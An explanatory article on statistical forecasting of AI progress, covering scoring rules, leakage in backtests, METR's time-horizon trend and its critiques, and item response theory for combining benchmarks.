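# Forecasting AI progress and adoption with probabilistic models, Bayesian networks and text mining

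## What a probabilistic forecast of AI progress is and how it is scored

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes instead of one predicted value. Weather services publish chances of rain, and the Bank of England publishes inflation forecasts as probability distributions. In artificial intelligence (AI), a forecaster might give a 70% probability that some system will score above 90% on a named test by the end of next year, or spread the probability over every score the best system could reach by then.

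Forecasters produce such numbers in several ways. Some extend a measured trend or simulate the research process. Others combine expert estimates in a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities), count how often topics appear in research papers, or fit growth curves to data on users and revenue. People also forecast by judgement alone, and their record is the natural benchmark for any statistical model.

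### Capability and adoption

Capability forecasts are about what AI systems can do. They may predict a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), the date of a milestone, or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. Adoption forecasts are about how much AI is used, measured by, for example, the share of firms with AI tools or the revenue of the companies that sell them. The growth of research topics measures where scientists put their effort.

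Adoption can lag far behind capability. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, listed reasons why a system that beats people on a test may still find no buyers. It may need expensive experts to adapt it to each new job. It may also do better than people in almost every case but fail catastrophically in the rest, which a company worried about lawsuits will not accept. Many jobs also combine different tasks, such as a waiter's job, which involves both carrying food and talking to guests.

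A 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests how much the distinction matters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report its median dates as 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording probably accounts for some of that 69-year gap, since different framings of the same definition moved answers by ten to 15 years. By early 2026, the central estimates for general AI from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s, earlier than either survey date.

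Scoring any forecast requires a rule for settling the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) pairs each yes-or-no question with a resolution rule that names the deciding source. "AI will transform research by 2028" has no such rule. "The best published score on this benchmark will exceed 90% by 31 December 2028" comes close because it gives a threshold and a date, but it doesn't name the source that will decide the outcome.

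### Updating a forecast with Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress has recently sped up. This is the prior, the probability before new evidence. A new system then gets an unusually high score. The forecaster judges that such a score has a 60% chance of occurring if progress has sped up and a 20% chance if it has not. Statisticians call these two probabilities likelihoods.

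Bayes' rule combines them. Out of 100 imagined worlds, progress has sped up in 30, and 18 of those 30 produce the high score. It has not sped up in the other 70, and 14 of those produce the score anyway. The score therefore appears in 32 worlds, and progress has sped up in 18 of them:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

This 56% is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 3 to 7 and the evidence is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so the posterior odds are 9 to 7. A second result of equal strength would bring them to 27 to 7, or 79%, but only if it carries separate information, so two similar tests of the same system do not count as two results.

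Because the arithmetic is fixed, forecasters can disagree only about the inputs. A sceptic who starts from the same prior but thinks the high score had a probability of 0.4 even without a speed-up arrives at a probability of 39%.

For a continuous quantity, such as the doubling time of a time horizon, the prior and the posterior are probability distributions over its possible values. Forecasters often summarise a posterior by a credible interval, a range that, according to the model, contains the true value with a stated probability. If the model has the wrong shape, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

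### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and the forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time.

Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% against a forecast of 10%, so this forecaster is less well calibrated despite being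 better informed.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Over the 100 cardinals, the informed forecast averages 0.0085 and the uniform one 0.0099, so the Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecast as better.

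The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Someone who believes 80% and states 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 100% instead gives an expected score of 0.20, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters can get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. Plain accuracy is not strictly proper, because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% equally as a "yes".

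The logarithmic score, or log score, is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident errors far more heavily.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
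| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score. The choice of rule can therefore change which forecaster ranks higher. If nine out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one 99.9% has an average Brier penalty of 0.10, which beats the 0.13 of a forecaster who gave each one 70%. Under the log score the order reverses, because the first forecaster averages 0.69 and the second 0.44. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The choice of rule has to depend on how the forecast will be used, and the log score is the better guide where a confident error could be ruinous.

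Many forecasts of AI progress concern a number, such as next year's best benchmark score, so the score has to assess the whole distribution. The most common rule for such outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score, according to Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*. It treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the result will be x or lower, one for every threshold x. The distribution implies a probability for each question, each probability gets a Brier score, and an integral adds up the scores over all thresholds. The total is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 60% and 80% scores 1.7 percentage points if the result is 70%, and 16.7 if the result is 90%. A prediction of exactly 70%, with no spread, scores 0 and 20 in the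 same two cases.

A score means little without a comparison. Paleka and colleagues calculate that someone who always forecasts the correct base rate b, the share of cases in which the event happens, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate, so a forecaster can look skilled by answering questions about rare events. A fair comparison uses the same questions for every forecaster and includes a simple baseline. The baseline can be the base rate for a yes-or-no question, and for a measured quantity it can be the persistence forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one observed.

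Outcomes are also correlated. In Paleka and colleagues' example, the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many political and economic questions about 2025, so one lucky guess about the winner could put a forecaster at the top of a ranking. Results on AI benchmarks plausibly share a cause too. If AI progress speeds up generally, forecasts for ten benchmarks will all be too low, and the ten errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

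### Precision, recall and the area under the curve

Forecasts from text mining, the extraction of measurable data from large collections of documents, often sort research topics into those that will grow and those that will not. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 topics will grow, a base rate of 5%, and that a model flags 100 topics, of which 30 grow. Its precision, the share of flagged topics that grow, is 30%. Its recall, the share of growing topics that it flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Flagging more topics usually raises recall and lowers precision. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the share of non-growing topics that the model flags by mistake, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen growing topic ranks above a randomly chosen non-growing one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.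 When few topics grow, the area can be high even if most of the flagged topics are wrong. In the example, the model wrongly flags only 7% of the non-growing topics, but these make up 70% of its list. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall for such data.

### Backtests, live forecasts and leakage

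A live forecast is one its author publishes before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call live scoring the gold standard, but it can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they fit a model to older data and score it on later data that already exist. They get results at once and can repeat the test over many past dates.

A backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance because its designer already knows what happened. Someone who fits a curve in 2026 to data ending in 2023 knows which kinds of curve held up and which benchmarks stayed in use long enough to be worth predicting. Anyone who tries twenty models on the same past data and reports the best one will also overstate its skill, even without meaning to.

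A further problem is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date enters a backtest. Sometimes the cause is revised data. Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest on them uses numbers that no investor had at the time. The relevant date is when the information was published. As *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* explains, UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 was still a fair question on 1 July, because the quarter had ended but the statistics office had not yet published its estimate.

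The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If it appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be "no", because the question could not have resolved "yes" before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer.

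Leakage is hardest to control when the forecaster is a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text) that can search the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 resolved questions, using its date filter to exclude pages from after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major later information, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%. One source of leakage was a database of missile launches that was dated 2017 but included launches its owners had added up to 2023. Another was an old article with a sidebar of new headlines.

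El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by giving one language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages, barely better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. They chose these questions because a page had revealed the answer to each one, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

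The model's training data may also contain text about the outcome, and even a small amount can distort the score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) treat a leaky forecast as a weighted average of the true outcome, with weight w, and the forecast the model would make without leakage. Leakage therefore multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score, which is the squared error, by (1 − w)². For example, a forecast of 60% for an event that happened scores 0.16 without leakage. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 80% and the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

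The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only questions that resolved after training ended, so that none of the models could have memorised an answer. Four of the five did markedly better on the older questions. Models legitimately have better information about times close to the end of their training, which produces the same pattern as leakage. A sudden jump in error exactly at the training cut-off is better evidence of leakage, as is a comparison with a similar model whose training stopped earlier.

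Careful backtests can still be useful. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of language model and research software on financial questions from before the end of the model's training, questions from after it that had already resolved, and questions that were still open. Scores were higher on the pre-cutoff questions in most comparisons, and stricter control of retrieved pages brought scores on the resolved post-cutoff questions closer to those on the open ones. A trend line fitted to a dozen benchmark scores has no training text that could leak the answers, so the main problems with its backtests are revised data and the hindsight of whoever drew the line.

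### Where the field stood in 2015 and 2020

Explicit modelling of AI progress is recent. In 2015 Brundage found many surveys on when AI would reach human level but little formal analysis of what drives progress. He proposed models with hardware as an explicit input, because faster chips improve existing algorithms and let researchers run more experiments. The models would also account for the human help a system needs to achieve a given result, and would track sub-fields such as vision and language separately, along with the difficulty of combining them in one system. The paper fitted no model to data, but it collected encouraging findings from earlier reviews. In those reviews, short-term technology forecasts had done better than long-term ones, quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones, and, in AI, models better than intuition.

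Five years later, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts what the field should work on. They used the Delphi technique, a multi-round survey in which participants see a summary of everyone's answers before scoring them. Of 32 invited experts, 15 answered and 12 went on to score the proposed questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

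| Method | Importance | Feasibility | Experts who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods (statistics plus judgement) | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Bayesian methods | 3.88 | 4.05 | 6 |
| Tech mining and bibliometrics | 3.67 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Item response theory | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2 |

Tech mining and bibliometrics extract trends from patents, papers and citations. Item response theory jointly estimates test takers' ability and the difficulty of questions. If one of the six raters changes a score by two points, the average moves by a third of a point, so the order of the middle rows means little. The low rating for item response theory comes from two people, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspected that many of the others did not know the method well.

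In the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue did so that year. The prediction is a famous success for extrapolation, but one correct forecast is little evidence of how often such extrapolations fail.

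The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62) and as fairly feasible (3.84). They rated how well long-term forecasts can work as the least feasible question (2.13). Gruetzemacher and colleagues attributed this to the long wait for outcomes and the vagueness of most old predictions. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues still found too few resolved forecasts to check calibration and no independent validation of the most influential models.

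## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

The 1995 chess extrapolation used a rating scale. General-purpose AI systems have no official rating, but in March 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed a substitute, the 50% time horizon on software tasks. These horizons rise roughly in a straight line with release date when plotted on a logarithmic scale, and many forecasts of AI progress simply extend the line.

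### How METR measures a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's suite of 228 tasks. Most are software engineering tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it as a success or a failure. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on the log scale (for one hour and four hours, it is two hours). It uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it could not get a valid time, often because too few people succeeded.

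Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times without help. The time the system takes does not count. A table records each attempt in one row, with the system, the task, the human time and whether the attempt succeeded.

For each system METR fits a logistic curve to these rows:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers to be estimated. The same equation in terms of odds is a straight line:

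ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best in METR's original study. It had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which means that β is about 1 and the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length. For a task that takes a person four hours, the curve puts the system's odds of success at 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

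METR chooses the h and β that give the best log score on the observed attempts. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, because they partly repeat each other. To measure uncertainty, METR refits the curve to many random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts, and uses the spread of the results as a confidence interval. Until March 2026, METR's code added a penalty term to the regression, so the published horizons differed slightly from the best-fitting values that the method called for.

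The last step is an ordinary regression of log horizon on release date for the systems that led the field when they came out:

log₂ h = a + D/d

D is the release date in months and d is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates the individual horizons without using release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a finding about the data and not a result of the method.

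### Doubling times and a worked extrapolation

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) found a faster pace in the most recent data. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell inside the old confidence intervals. However, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, pointed out that the trend through recent systems was much steeper than the original one.

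| Period and source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024, Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025, Greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2024 and 2025, version 1.1 | 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only, version 1.1 | 3 months | 16 times |

Small differences in the doubling time matter because they compound. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be h₀ × 2^(t/d). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. For the end of 2026, 13 months later, a seven-month doubling time gives 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours, while a four-month doubling time gives 5 × 2^(13/4), or about 48 hours.

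The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, these figures were used to argue that there was too little data for firm conclusions. Extrapolating from the two ends of the interval gives 7 to 74 hours on the seven-month trend and 17 to 194 hours on the four-month trend. It is safer to extrapolate from the fitted line than from the latest system, because the line averages out some of the errors in individual horizons.

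### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because the recent pace might be faster.

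Starting from five hours, her 15-hour figure implies a doubling time of 8.2 months, her median 5.7 months and her 40-hour figure 4.3 months. She therefore gave only a 20% chance to a doubling time shorter than 4.3 months. Version 1.1, released two weeks later, put the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 at four months.

The forecast looked too low within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra put more weight on the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March she wrote that a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year was no longer very plausible,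 and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

Extrapolating from the 12-hour horizon in February supports the first of these judgements more strongly than the second. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the old pace, it would reach 32 hours after ten more months, which is above her January median but below her 80th percentile. At the four-month pace, it would reach 68 hours. To reach 100 hours in that time, it would have to double every 3.3 months.

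Cotra's January forecast very probably predicted too little progress, but nobody will be able to say exactly how much too little, because METR's original task suite cannot provide the measurement needed. The original series ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and any later time horizon will come from a different set of tasks.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. In August he reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Judging by the estimate for Opus 4.6, models reached an eight-hour horizon about half a year later.

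### Which curve to extend

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss tested the assumption of a constant doubling time with a Bayesian version of item response theory, in which AI systems are the test takers and tasks are the questions. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans plus a random amount specific to that task, and the ability of AI systems follows a chosen trend over time.

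He tried four trends. The linear one corresponds to a constant doubling time. The quadratic one speeds up steadily, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating one levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well, both in calibration and on a form of log score that predicts each observation from the others. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart:

| Trend | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% credible interval | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% credible interval |
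|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The saturating trend almost never reached either horizon. The doubling time under the linear trend was 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1).

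Each interval in the table assumes that its own trend is correct. For the 125-year horizon, the linear and quadratic intervals overlap by less than a year. A forecast that also accounts for uncertainty about which trend is correct would have to mix the trends, weighting each by how probable the forecaster thinks it is. The trends fit the data about equally well, so the data barely change the prior weights. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the measurements contained almost no information about it. They did provide evidence against growth slower than exponential, because the power law bent upwards.

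Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used a different test in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, comparing curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A one-off change of this kind is compatible with a new, steeper straight line, and the dates would then be closer to Moss's linear row than to his quadratic one. If AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the quadratic row is the better guide. Past data cannot show which explanation is right, because the two agree about 2024 and 2025.

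Other forecasters expected the growth to slow. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's horizons. The curve's inflection point, after which growth weakens, was in June 2025. If that were right, each later month should have added fewer hours than the month before. Instead, the leading horizon rose from about five hours in November to about 12 in February, a bigger gain in three months than in all the years up to November. The rise also conflicts with a sigmoid in the logarithm of the horizon, because doubling times should then have lengthened. The February estimate, for Opus 4.6, was too noisy to refute the hypothesis by itself, since its interval began at 5.3 hours. But METR's later measurements also show continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check.

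*METR Time Horizons* gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It attributed the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 largely to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they could not keep doing so for much longer. The paper's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with an eventual return to doubling every seven months. The doubling time reported for METR's November 2026 update is about 3.6 months, so no slowdown was visible by then, although a trend fitted over several years would be slow to show one.

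### Horizons at 80% success

A system that fails half the time is of limited use where failures are serious or hard to notice, so many readers look at METR's 80% horizons instead. These are less reliable because the logistic curve has only two parameters, which together determine both ends of the curve. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of its method that getting better at very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

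Moss made the stronger criticism that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He based this on the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Suppose a system has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. If half of the tasks of that length are easier, with odds eight times better, and half are harder, with odds eight times worse, the system's chances are 97% and 33%, which average 65%. That length is therefore the system's 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty, but its 80% horizon for randomly chosen tasks is shorter. The 50% horizon doesn't have this problem, because the same spread gives chances of 89% and 11%, which average 50%.

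For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR had published a figure of 15 minutes. Changing the definition of the horizon delayed his forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the trend.

In the comments, METR staff disputed the criticism. They fit their curve to every attempt on every task, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens their 80% horizon. Moss accepted that he had wrongly described METR's figure as the one for average tasks, but doubted that it matched the figure for random tasks either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also for randomly chosen tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of tasks whose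 human times were only estimates. Moss's model counts errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. The factor of ten therefore depends heavily on how the analyst treats tasks that nobody has timed.

### Errors in the human times

Untimed tasks are most common among the longest tasks, where they matter most. The same statistician said that about five of the 30 or so longest tasks had measured times. He also recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

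*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examined how much errors in the measured human times affect the trend. The reanalysis let these times vary within their uncertainty instead of treating them as exact. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

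The logarithm explains this stability. If every human time is too short by the same factor k, every horizon is also too short by k, and log₂ h is off by the same amount for all systems, so the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. With a four-month doubling time, an error of 2.3 times shifts every forecast date by about five months. In Moss's analysis, switching from a linear to a quadratic trend moved the mean date for a 125-year horizon by 31 months, so the choice of curve matters far more than the accuracy of the measured human times.

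An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easier ones. As a result, METR would understate the newest systems' horizons the most, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. Testing this requires data that METR has not published.

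### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI system by a constant amount. Even perfect measurements of human time would not settle whether this is true. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption and replaced the straight line in log time with a monotone spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces that can flatten or steepen but never reverse direction. All 26 AI systems in their study share one spline, so it converts human time to AI difficulty in the same way for every system.

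The spline is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI system than a two-minute one. So going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

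To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two spline models had better average scores on all 12 measures, including versions of the Brier score and the log score, than a logistic model in which all systems share one slope. That logistic model had done better than METR's usual version. The second spline model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way. All attempts succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

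Most of the improvement came from older systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest systems, so the correction barely changes an extrapolation that starts from the current frontier. The test also held out tasks rather than future systems, so it provides evidence about the measurement of today's horizons but not about how well anyone can predict future ones.

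The second spline model also gives each system an ability score without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the spline model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be tracking a general ability for software tasks, expressed in hours for convenience. The steady trend would then be a trend in ability, and a forecast in hours also assumes that the curve converting ability into hours stays straight for tasks longer than any in the suite.

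Cotra gives a reason why measured horizons might rise sharply with little gain in ability. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually split a project of many months into pieces of a few weeks. If AI systems could do the same, a system that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how long they take a large team. Nguyen and Fithian note that horizons could also stall while ability kept rising, if the conversion curve became unusually steep beyond the present range.

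### The November 2026 update and work that needs judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes a capability index (MCI) as well as time horizons. It also covers more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

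Results were weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at these tasks, though. METR rated newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best systems a year earlier. Two ratings a year apart are too few to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

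Training methods are a plausible cause of the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR's original suite consisted entirely of tasks with automatic scoring. An extrapolation from that suite is therefore a forecast about checkable software work, and it applies to other work only if progress there is equally fast.

Company data suggest that AI's time horizons are much shorter in real research work than METR's trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on that trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the trend figures from a broader index of AI ability, so they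 are not METR measurements. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time, without changing the growth rate. But Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If that continues, a doubling time from METR's suite will be too short for real research work, and adjusting the starting point will not correct for it.

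## Combining many benchmarks into one ability score

METR's trend depends on one suite of software tasks, which is no longer hard enough to measure the best systems. Other benchmarks also become too easy as systems improve. Donahue (2026) reports in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that GPT-4 scored 36% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, in March 2023 and Claude Mythos scored 94.5% in April 2026. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% in July 2026. A curve that levels off at 100% avoids predicting impossible scores, but it cannot predict how later systems will do on harder questions.

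Evaluators respond by moving to harder tests, so old and new systems have few tests in common. No benchmark covered all 19 systems in Donahue's comparison, and a larger collection from 2026 has scores for only 6% of possible pairs of test taker and benchmark. A simple average of these scores would penalise a system for taking hard tests. Item response theory avoids this by estimating each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. It comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams.

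### How item response theory joins the tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, gives each system a single ability score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the equation behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A system with an ability of 150 has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. On the same benchmark, an ability of 140 would give 50%, 160 would give 88% and 170 would give 95%. Each extra ten points of ability adds less as the score approaches 100%.

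Turning the equation round gives the ability that a score s implies:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

On this benchmark, a score increase from 50% to 52% adds 0.8 points to the ability estimate, while an increase from 95% to 97% adds 5.3. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore change a top system's estimate a lot, unless the estimate also includes results from harder tests.

To fit the model, a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. With four options, random answers score 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 60%.

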